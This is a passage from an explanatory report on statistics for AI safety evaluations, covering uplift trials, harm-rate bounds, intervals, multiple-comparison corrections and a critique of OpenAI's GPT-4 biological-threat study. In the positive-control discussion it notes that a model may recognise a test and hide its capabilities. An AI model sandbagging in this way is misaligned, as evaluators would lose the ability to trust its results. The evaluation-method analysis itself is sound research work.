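This changes which mistake the evaluator controls. In an ordinary test, the worked trial would miss a rise from 10% to 20% about 60% of the time, but it would wrongly pass a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin only about 5% of the time. The price is that small trials of harmless systems often fail. If AI access makes no difference and 10% of people succeed in both arms, a trial with 50 per arm passes only about half the time. For 80% power it needs

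n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90/0.10² ≈ 112 people per arm

If AI access adds a harmless 2 points, the trial needs about 190 people per arm. With a 5-point margin, it would need about 446 per arm even if the true effect were zero.

Drug regulators have used this logic for suspected harms. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, discuss the PRECISION trial, which compared the rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death among patients taking the painkiller celecoxib or one of two older drugs. Its designers set a margin of 1.33 for the hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events on celecoxib divided by the rate on naproxen. They needed about 24,000 patients to collect about 600 events. Trials of AI uplift are far smaller, so they can pass only with wide margins or tasks at which people often succeed.

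Ganju and Rom also object to how researchers usually label the results. By convention, a drug that is worse by less than the margin is "non-inferior", while one that is better by the same amount is "superior". They would call both drugs clinically similar to the comparison treatment and report separately whether each was statistically worse or better. In their terms, the trial with 2,000 people per arm found AI access to be statistically worse but practically similar. Whether that is reassuring depends on the margin, since two extra successes per hundred people may be acceptable for a routine laboratory exercise but not for a weapon.

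An equivalence test sets a margin in each direction and succeeds only if the whole interval lies between the two. It suits a developer who wants to show that a cheaper filter performs the same as an expensive one. Tanboga also describes conditional equivalence testing, which Campbell and Gustafson proposed in 2018. Researchers run the ordinary test first, then an equivalence test if the result is not significant. If neither succeeds, they report the trial as inconclusive, a category that ordinary significance testing lacks.

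These tests work only if the evaluator fixes the margin before seeing the results, since anyone who picks it afterwards can always find one wide enough to pass. A carelessly run trial is also more likely to pass. Suppose AI access adds 10 points for people who use it, but half of the AI arm never opens the system. The average rise is then 5 points, and a trial with 200 people per arm would pass a 10-point margin about 45% of the time. Before accepting such a result, a reader should check that participants actually used the AI system.

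### When no harm appears at all

Benchmarks and agent tests often end with no harmful results. If each prompt independently produces a harmful reply with probability p, the probability of none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the 95% level, is the one that would give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one harmful reply in 174 prompts. For 20 agent runs, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

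The exact formula is the zero-harm case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. For k harmful results, the upper bound is the harm rate at which k or fewer would occur 5% of the time. One harmful reply in 520 gives an upper bound of 0.91%. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper bound for zero harmful replies in 520 to 0.71%.

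Kaur goes further and calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, a higher one and a lower one that is half as large. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is

(0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰ = 0.073

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 7%, so the clean result is strong evidence against it. The same result provides almost no evidence when the harm is rarer. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability of the higher rate drops only from 50% to 44%.

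The table gives the number of prompts that Kaur's formulas require, with the lower rate always half the higher one.

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards the lower rate by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

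The required shift in the odds depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from missing a real harm divided by the loss from a false alarm. Kaur sets the feasible maximum at 100,000 prompts. Within that limit, a clean result cannot shift the odds by even a factor of two if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

At a 1% harm rate, AdvBench meets the requirement for a tenfold shift but has only about 23% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one, so a suite can be large enough to bound one model's rate but too small to compare two.

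Recalculation reproduces every sample size in the table and the bound of 0.57%. Kaur's simulated power for the eight test suites ranges from 15% for the smallest to 59% for the largest, and the normal approximation gives 16% and 59%. But the paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and it assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them. The choice of hypotheses also matters. A rate of 0.5% is still one harmful reply in every 200 prompts, so evidence favoring 0.5% over 1% is far from showing that a model is safe. If the comparison were between 1% and zero, a tenfold shift would take 230 prompts, about half as many.

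One of Kaur's headline claims is that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result in 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm. This is easy to misread, because at that rate one would expect about five harmful replies, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly seven. A clean result favours that rate even more strongly. Kaur acknowledges later in the paper that a single harm can favour the lower rate. It is evidence for the higher rate only when the expected number of harms is small.

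### Could the test have found the harm?

The calculations so far assume that the prompts can elicit the harmful behaviour, but a clean result may only mean that the prompts were weak. Kaur accounts for this with two probabilities: q₁, the chance that a testing procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent attempts without harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

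Suppose a team of expert testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the testers would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than the single campaign provides. A high success rate is useful only if it differs between dangerous and acceptable models. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur offers no measurements of them.

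Evaluators can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the procedure fails to draw out the capability from that model, failing to find it in a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how well their tests perform on them. Even a good positive control can mislead if the new model recognises the test and hides what it can do. An uplift trial could use a similar check, such as a third arm in which participants work with an expert tutor. If they did no better than the internet-only arm, a null result for AI would mainly show that the task or the time limit was unsuitable.

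A bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a harm rate below 0.57% on AdvBench doesn't limit the rate for a different mixture of requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

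### Intervals that hold in small samples

The approximate interval at the start of this section relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The approximation can fail badly with few observations or with rates near 0% or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data many times, also contained the true rate less often than they should.

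Two alternatives performed well. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a normal-approximation test would not reject when the standard error is calculated from that rate instead of the observed one. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, then updating on the data. For an agent that acts harmfully in 0 or 1 of 20 runs, the two-sided 95% intervals are as follows.

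| Method | 0 harmful runs in 20 | 1 harmful run in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −5% to 15% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |

After 20 clean runs, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width at 0%, as if the agent were certain never to act harmfully. The other three methods agree closely. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals to Clopper-Pearson, which is wider than necessary on average. But their main simulation drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, whereas harm rates are often close to zero. The extra width also makes a safety claim more cautious. With no harms in 520 prompts, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.52%, but a model with exactly that harm rate would produce a clean result almost 7% of the time. At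 the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.57%, that probability is 5%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran newer simulations of evaluations with up to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. When two models answer the same prompts, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which performed better in the worst cases than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired data. No bootstrap method reached its nominal coverage on paired yes-or-no data, even with 100 items. Arawjo did not validate any interval for comparing separate groups of people, which is the usual design of an uplift trial. Newcombe's method is a reasonable choice for that design because it builds the interval for the difference from a Wilson interval for each arm.

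All of these intervals depend on the scoring being correct. Many evaluators use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and Arawjo found that ordinary statistical tests on such scores can produce many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. When an evaluation finds no harmful replies, the greater worry is that the judge missed some. If a judge recognises only 70% of harmful replies and finds none across 520 prompts, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 0.82%. Arawjo recommends having people score a random sample of the replies and using their scores to correct the judge's.

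### Prompts and answers that are not independent

The intervals also assume independent observations, but similar prompts are correlated, and so are answers from one person. The usual correction, which reduced 500 prompts to 263 in Kaur's earlier example, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Clustering multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect, so dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose researchers run an agent 50 times in each of four scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 200 runs carry about as much information about the agent's average harm rate as 13 independent ones.

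The correction is only a rough guide for clean results. If the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 274, which would put the upper bound at 1.09%. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate. That model gives a bound of about 0.82%. Either figure is better than 0.57%, which treats the prompts as independent, but evaluators can calculate them only if they know or can estimate the correlation. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found none that gave this information. Only one result in the nine reports included exact numbers of both harms and trials.

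A common alternative is clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these also produced intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. A few clusters provide little information about how much clusters differ.

### What hierarchical Bayesian models add

A hierarchical model estimates a separate rate for each person, prompt family or scenario, along with a shared distribution from which those rates are assumed to be drawn. This is a compromise between pooling all the data and analysing each group alone. Suppose the harm rate averages 5% across scenarios and the shared distribution carries as much weight as 20 runs. The estimated rate for a scenario with 4 harmful runs in 20 is then (1 + 4)/(20 + 20) = 12.5%, instead of the observed 20%, and the estimate for a scenario with none in 20 is 2.5%, instead of zero.

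This pull towards the average, called shrinkage, reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking out the most extreme of many small results. But if one scenario really does provoke an agent far more than the others, shrinkage will make its estimated harm rate too low until there are enough runs to outweigh the average.

Hierarchical models also handle repeated measurements. *HiBayES*, which Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025, is a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies it to evaluations that end early, pooling results from several tests and using shrinkage to settle comparisons that were undecided on their own. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutoring, uses hierarchical regression because each participant used and rated every system several times, and treating those ratings as independent would have made the results look more certain than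 they were. Questions can also be treated as a sample, just as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) treats both its participants and the faces they saw as samples so that its conclusions can extend beyond them.

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that an effect is large or negligible. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) calculates the probability that two systems are practically equivalent, which an ordinary significance test cannot provide. This probability depends on the prior, the distribution describing how plausible each effect size was before the data were collected.

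In small trials, the result can depend heavily on the prior. For the trial with 6 successes against 5, a sceptical prior might centre the effect of AI access on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The probability of a rise above 10 points is then about 1%. A pessimistic prior with the same spread, centred on a rise of 10 points, gives about 21%. Tanboga recommends using at least a sceptical, an optimistic and a pessimistic prior, and trusting a conclusion that holds under all of them. Here the probability ranges from 1% to 21%, so the trial has not settled whether AI access raises the success rate by more than 10 points.

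Other non-significant results still suggest harm when read with their intervals. Tanboga describes a trial of a technique for opening the lungs of patients on ventilators, in which the odds ratio for harm was 1.27, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.63. The p-value was 0.057, so a reader who looked only at that would have recorded no significant harm. A later Bayesian analysis put the probability of harm at about 94%, even with a prior that favoured the technique.

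Hierarchical models do not create information about groups that nobody tested. Three or four scenarios provide little evidence of how much scenarios differ in general, so the result depends largely on the prior. Choosing the model also gives researchers more freedom in the analysis, which matters if they choose it after seeing the data, as Hong and colleagues did with the hierarchical model for their laboratory trial.

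### An uplift study in which ten people gave most of the answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, shows why readers need to know which observations were independent. It covered eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding and long design tasks, usually one task each, and had AI access for the whole task or not at all. There were 206 written questions, most assigned to one or two people, so the ten people probably gave about 400 answers.

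The main result was an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, which overstates the gain, because odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison.

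The researchers don't fully describe how they handled repeated answers. They describe models with separate effects for each participant and question for features of the written responses, such as length and expressed confidence. For accuracy, they say only that the estimate adjusts for variability. They may have used a similar model, since models with question effects often produce a gap between adjusted and raw scores like the one here. The adjusted accuracy is 17%, while the raw scores with AI on five of the six written task sets ranged from 25% to 42%.

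The conclusion that AI helped does not depend on this. The reported interval implies a standard error of 0.245 for the log odds ratio, and clustering would have to increase the variance roughly ninefold before the interval reached 1 (no effect). That is unlikely, because the same ten people worked both with and without AI, so differences in their general ability largely cancel out. The size of the effect is less certain. If some people gain much more from AI than others, ten people are a small sample for estimating the average gain, even if each person answers many questions.

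The study also reports a null result on Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design task that about 15 people took. Those with AI scored 53% on average and those without scored 58%, and the paper calls the two groups statistically similar. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, the 95% interval for the effect of AI would run from about −27 to +18 points. The researchers suggest that AI helped less here because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. That may be right, but with so few people the study could also have missed a substantial uplift.

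## Find out how the harm finding was selected and count the comparisons

The calculations so far assume that researchers would have reported the same comparison whatever the data had shown. But researchers often arrive at a harm finding by looking through many outcomes and reporting the one that stands out. Before interpreting the p-value, a reader needs to know whether the researchers planned that comparison and how many others they could have reported instead.

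### Compare the registration, the analysis plan and the report

A reader can start by checking whether the study was registered before data collection began. Registries usually keep earlier versions, and the relevant one is the last filed before the first participant was enrolled or the first run started. It should give the outcome, the participants, the comparison and the expected direction of the difference. The analysis plan adds the statistical test, the rules for excluding data and any correction for multiple tests. Researchers often finish the plan after registering the study, which is not a problem if nobody had yet seen results broken down by arm.

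Next, list every comparison in the report, including those in appendices and footnotes. Add any planned outcome that is missing from the report, because researchers may have dropped it when it showed nothing. Then compare the harm finding with the plan.

| Class of finding | How to recognise it | How to read its p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The plan names it as the main test, and the outcome, participants, analysis and direction all match | At face value |
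| Planned secondary | The plan lists it among the other outcomes | Correct for the number of planned secondary tests |
| Planned outcome, other participants | The plan names the outcome but not this subset of people | As post-hoc, counting the subsets that were available |
| Post-hoc | The outcome or the analysis is not in the plan | As a lead, because the number of alternatives is unknown |
| Untested direction | The planned one-sided test looked for the opposite effect | Use the two-sided p-value |

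A finding is no longer primary if it departs from the planned primary analysis in even one respect. Suppose the plan compares everyone assigned to the AI arm with everyone assigned to the internet-only arm, but the report gives the uplift only for people who opened the AI system. Random assignment balanced the whole arms, but people who choose to use the system may be more capable or more motivated than those who don't, so the comparison could show uplift even if the system gave no help. The finding's class determines how much weight the p-value deserves. Whether the harm is real and how severely the data tested the claim are separate questions.

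*Mind the GAP* (2026) makes it easy to trace how its findings were selected. The study tested whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with software tools. It had 18 planned comparisons, three for each of six models, and 16 remained significant after the researchers corrected for all 18. They also broke the results down by subject area and scenario, but labelled those analyses exploratory and did not correct their p-values. The main tests pooled repeated runs as if they were independent, which understates the standard errors. When the researchers checked the results using one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 comparisons stayed significant.

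Many AI evaluations have no public plan to compare with the report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited public reporting on 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had only about 11% of the documentation in its scheme. Its reporting framework includes preregistration but leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries, because published papers may not record them. Researchers who study dangerous tasks may also have good reason to keep a protocol private. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes run secure registries with restricted access and independent review before data collection. Without a dated plan, outsiders cannot verify that an analysis was planned, so it is safer to treat it as post-hoc and count the alternatives.

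### Harm in the direction that the test ignored

As the safeguard example in the first section showed, researchers who reverse a one-sided test after seeing the data have two chances of a false positive. If the safeguard has no effect and they use the 5% level in both directions, the total error rate is

P(z > 1.645) + P(z < −1.645) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

*Failing the Future*, which reports three unsuccessful attempts to replicate a psychology experiment, explains that a one-sided test cannot make even an extreme result in the opposite direction significant. Reversing the test after seeing the result can produce significance where a two-sided test would not. If the protected model does worse by 1.8 standard errors, the reversed test gives a p-value of 0.036, but a two-sided test gives 0.072. In *One-Tailed versus Two-Tailed Hypotheses Tests*, MacDougall calls it "conceptually unsound and deceitful"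 to halve a two-sided p-value after seeing the outcome, and reversing a one-sided test has much the same effect.

The two-sided p-value is the fairest one to report, but it does not fully correct the error rate. The planned test had already used the whole 5%, so claiming harm at 2.5% still brings the total to 7.5%. These totals combine false claims of benefit with false claims of harm, though. For someone who cares only about false claims of harm, the rate is still 5% if the researchers would have tested for harm at that level in every trial, which readers rarely know.

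Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, argues that one-sided tests control false positives as well as two-sided tests do and have more power, as long as researchers clearly preregister them. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* also defends them, on the grounds that a drug that does nothing and a drug that hurts patients lead to the same decision, which is not to use it. That argument works for a new drug nobody is taking yet, but less well for a safeguard already in place, since a developer can tolerate a useless filter for a while but should remove one that increases harm. Moyé (2006), in *One-Sided Versus Two-Sided Testing*, objects that physicians who test only for benefit assume their treatment can do no harm, an assumption that has repeatedly proved wrong and dangerous to patients.

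Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the 5% between the two directions in the plan. They might allow 2.5% for each, or 4% for harm and 1% for benefit if they are more worried about missing a harm. Uplift trials rarely have this problem, because their one-sided tests are normally in the direction of harm.

### How false positives accumulate

If no effect exists, a single test at significance level α avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. For k independent tests, the probability that all of them avoid one is (1 − α)ᵏ. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive, is therefore

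FWER = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at α = 0.05 is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. Even Perneger (1998), *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, a well-known argument against correcting for multiple tests, gives the 64% figure.

Solving the equation for α gives the threshold each test needs to keep the family-wise rate at 5%. For 5 tests, this threshold, called the Šidák correction, is 1 − 0.95^(1/5) = 0.0102. Its derivation assumes the tests are independent, but outcomes measured on the same people rarely are. The Bonferroni correction doesn't need that assumption, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of k tests has a false-positive rate of 0.05/k, the family-wise rate can't exceed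 5%, however the tests are related. For 5 tests the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, which is only slightly stricter than Šidák's.

The Bonferroni correction is more conservative when the tests largely repeat one another. If 50 tests always gave the same answer, they would amount to one test, and Bonferroni would hold its false-positive rate to 0.1% instead of 5%.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg on the same p-values

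Suppose a trial measures AI uplift on five tasks and gets one-sided p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.31. Four are below 0.05. The table compares each p-value with its threshold under three methods.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 (significant) | 0.010 (significant) | 0.010 (significant) |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 (significant) | 0.020 (significant) |
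| 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 (significant) |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.31 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/5 and keeps one result.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The thresholds can rise because, if the first finding is real, only the other four tests can produce a false positive. Here, two results remain significant. Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni under the same conditions and always finds at least as many significant results, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001), a review of methods for biomedical research, describes Bonferroni as the simplest procedure but often an inefficient one.

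The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/5, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/5, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones, which gives three results here. The method allows an occasional false positive among many real findings, so it suits a team choosing several possible harms to follow up. Its usual guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related.

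Many reports give adjusted p-values instead of thresholds. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with five tests 0.012 becomes 0.060. Analysts normally cap the product at 1, but *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) deliberately leaves it uncapped for a drug trial with ten comparisons, and one p-value of 0.908 becomes 9.08. An adjusted p-value can be compared with 0.05, but it is not the probability that chance alone would produce that particular result.

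All three methods need a value for k, and k depends on which tests form the family. If researchers choose the family after seeing the results, they can make it too small. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies Holm's method to eight highlighted comparisons, seven of which stay significant. The researchers acknowledge that they chose these eight after the results were available. The correction therefore covers only these eight, not the larger set they came from.

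Correcting for multiple comparisons hardly matters when a difference is very large. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared three models on ten prompts, which makes 30 pairwise tests, and did not correct for them. On one prompt, one model showed the scored behaviour in 4.1% of responses and another in 70.7%. The p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁷, which would remain significant under any plausible correction. The third model's rate on that prompt was 9.3%, and its difference from 4.1% had a p-value of 0.016, which a Bonferroni correction would raise to 0.48.

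### How much power the corrections leave

Arawjo compared these methods in simulations for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. In each simulated evaluation, between 3 and 20 models answered the same items. Power was the probability that the truly best model differed significantly from every other model, a demanding standard. The table also includes two methods that Arawjo recommends, Shaffer's procedure and Romano-Wolf. Shaffer's procedure is a variant of Holm's that uses logical links between comparisons (if A equals B and B equals C, A must equal C). Romano-Wolf resamples the data to account for correlations between the tests.

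| Data | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer | Romano-Wolf | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass or fail | 21% | 22% | 23% | 23% | 26% |
| Simulated ratings from 1 to 5 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 41% | 44% |
| Simulated continuous scores | 39% | 41% | 42% | 42% | 46% |
| Real benchmark data, pass or fail | 12% | 13% | 15% | 14% | 15% |

Switching from Bonferroni to Holm adds only about one percentage point of power. Benjamini-Hochberg adds more, but partly because it controls a weaker error rate. Arawjo reports a single average power for each method, and the simulated evaluations had up to 1,000 items. The figures for real data come from samples of 10 to 100 items, so they are the better guide to small evaluations.

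The corrections were much stricter than intended in the smallest samples. With 15 pass-or-fail items, Bonferroni and Holm each produced a false positive in only 0.2% of simulated evaluations, although the limit was 5%. The rate was 1% with 30 items and 2.6% with 100. This is partly because the underlying test is already conservative when there are few items.

Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. But if any model has fewer than five of the rarer outcome, such as harmful replies, Romano-Wolf can give too many false positives and Shaffer's procedure is safer. This exception affects many safety evaluations. The power figures do not transfer directly to uplift trials because the models were tested on the same items.

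### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

A dispute over these corrections followed OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024). The study's 100 participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university-level biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

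Each participant worked on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students.

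OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for every metric, task and cohort. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. In a footnote, it added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that metric and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

The report does not state how many tests the correction covered. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts would make 50 tests, for a threshold of 0.001. The smallest true difference a one-sided test can detect with 80% power, measured in standard deviations of the participants' scores, is

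(z + 0.842) × √(2/25)

Here z is 1.645 for a single test and 3.090 at the 0.001 threshold. The table shows how the result changes with the number of comparisons in the family.

| Tests in the family | Threshold | Detectable difference at 80% power | Power to detect 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 27% |

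If all 50 tests formed one family, the study could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. To still detect differences of 0.7 standard deviations, it would have needed about 63 people per group. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects with this sample. Walsh (2024) also pointed out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who found most of the information could score much like someone who found none.

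The footnote also allows a rough check on "at most a mild uplift". If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, which OpenAI does not make clear, the standard error must have been below about 0.52 for the gain to be significant in a one-sided t-test. At that limit, the two-sided 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 1.9 points. A smaller standard error would narrow the interval, but the non-significant result does not itself justify the words "at most".

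### Was Gary Marcus right?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and understated the risk. He said the Bonferroni correction suits cases where someone tries many unrelated hypotheses and reports the one that works. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and a t-test on total accuracy would have answered it without any correction.

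Total accuracy was a natural choice for a single test. It gives each person one score, so correlation between the tasks causes no difficulty, and it pools small gains that are hard to detect separately. Guidance from MPOG (2025), a research consortium in anaesthesia, similarly suggests that researchers with several outcomes may want to choose a primary one or a global measure instead of adjusting p-values. But OpenAI's report does not name total accuracy as a primary endpoint or cite a preregistration, and OpenAI could also have chosen total completeness or a single cohort. A sceptical reader might therefore correct for two to ten comparisons, not 50. The footnote omits the exact p-value, so we can't tell whether the result would still be significant after that correction. Walsh says the results would have been significant without the original correction, but the footnote covers only total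 accuracy.

Marcus also noted that experts were four times more likely to succeed at the formulation task with GPT-4, counting a score of at least 8 out of 10 as success. The numbers were 4 of 25 with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without. Fisher's exact test adds the probabilities of getting four or five of the five successes in the GPT-4 group by chance:

(12,650 × 25 + 53,130)/2,118,760 = 0.17

Newcombe's interval for the 12-point difference runs from −6 to +31 points. The fourfold ratio comes from three extra people. The result is for one of five tasks, formulation, in one of two cohorts, and OpenAI also tried several thresholds for success. A trial would need about 77 experts per arm to have 80% power to detect a rise from 4% to 16%.

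His other statistical argument compares the experts' results to coin flips. On all five tasks, more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it. Five coins all land tails one time in 32, or about 3%, so he considered the pattern significant "even by that crude measure". The comparison would work if different people had done each task, but the same 50 experts did all five. If chance put more of the capable experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task, so the five results aren't independent the way coin flips are.

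The problem grows with the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks. If the group differences are normally distributed and the model has no effect, the probability that all five favour the GPT-4 group is 3% at a correlation of zero, about 10% at 0.3 and 17% at 0.5. A correlation of only 0.1 brings it above 5%. The same objection applies to an argument Marcus quotes from a colleague, which relies partly on nine of ten comparisons pointing the same way.

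Consistent results can still be persuasive. The statistical software company GraphPad describes a heart-disease drug trial in which patients did better on the drug in all 25 subgroups, and every difference was statistically significant. It argues that such consistency makes correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary. The subgroups divided the same patients by sex, age, smoking and other traits, so they were not 25 independent confirmations, but each result was significant on its own. The coin-flip argument, by contrast, uses only the direction of five differences.

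Better methods exist for combining related outcomes. *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives* describes tests that look for a general tendency for one group to do better across a set of outcomes, while controlling false positives. A permutation test would also work. It repeatedly reassigns participants to the two groups at random and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one. Each person's five scores stay together, so the test accounts for the correlation between tasks. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* uses simulated correlated outcomes and one-sided tests to look for further ways to gain power from several measures.

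Marcus's main complaint is therefore valid, because correcting across dozens of tests made a sensible overall comparison look like one of many run in search of a significant result. His two supporting calculations add little. He asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the matter far better than reanalysing data from 25 people per group.

### The case against any correction

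Some epidemiologists would have left the 50 tests uncorrected. Rothman (1990) made the classic argument in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. If a null hypothesis is true, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, however many tests the researcher runs. More tests produce more errors only because there are more opportunities for them. Correction reduces those errors but causes researchers to miss more real effects. Rothman also rejected chance as the default explanation for what researchers observe, and thought researchers should not penalise themselves for following leads that might be wrong.

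Perneger compared using the Bonferroni correction to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests and learning only that some are abnormal. Andrew Frane replies that this describes a single overall test. Bonferroni lets researchers draw a conclusion about each hypothesis, and it limits false positives even when some of the other effects are real. Critics also object that the verdict on one outcome depends on how many others the researchers tested. This is odd if the outcome was planned and stands alone, but reasonable if the researchers reported it because it was the most extreme.

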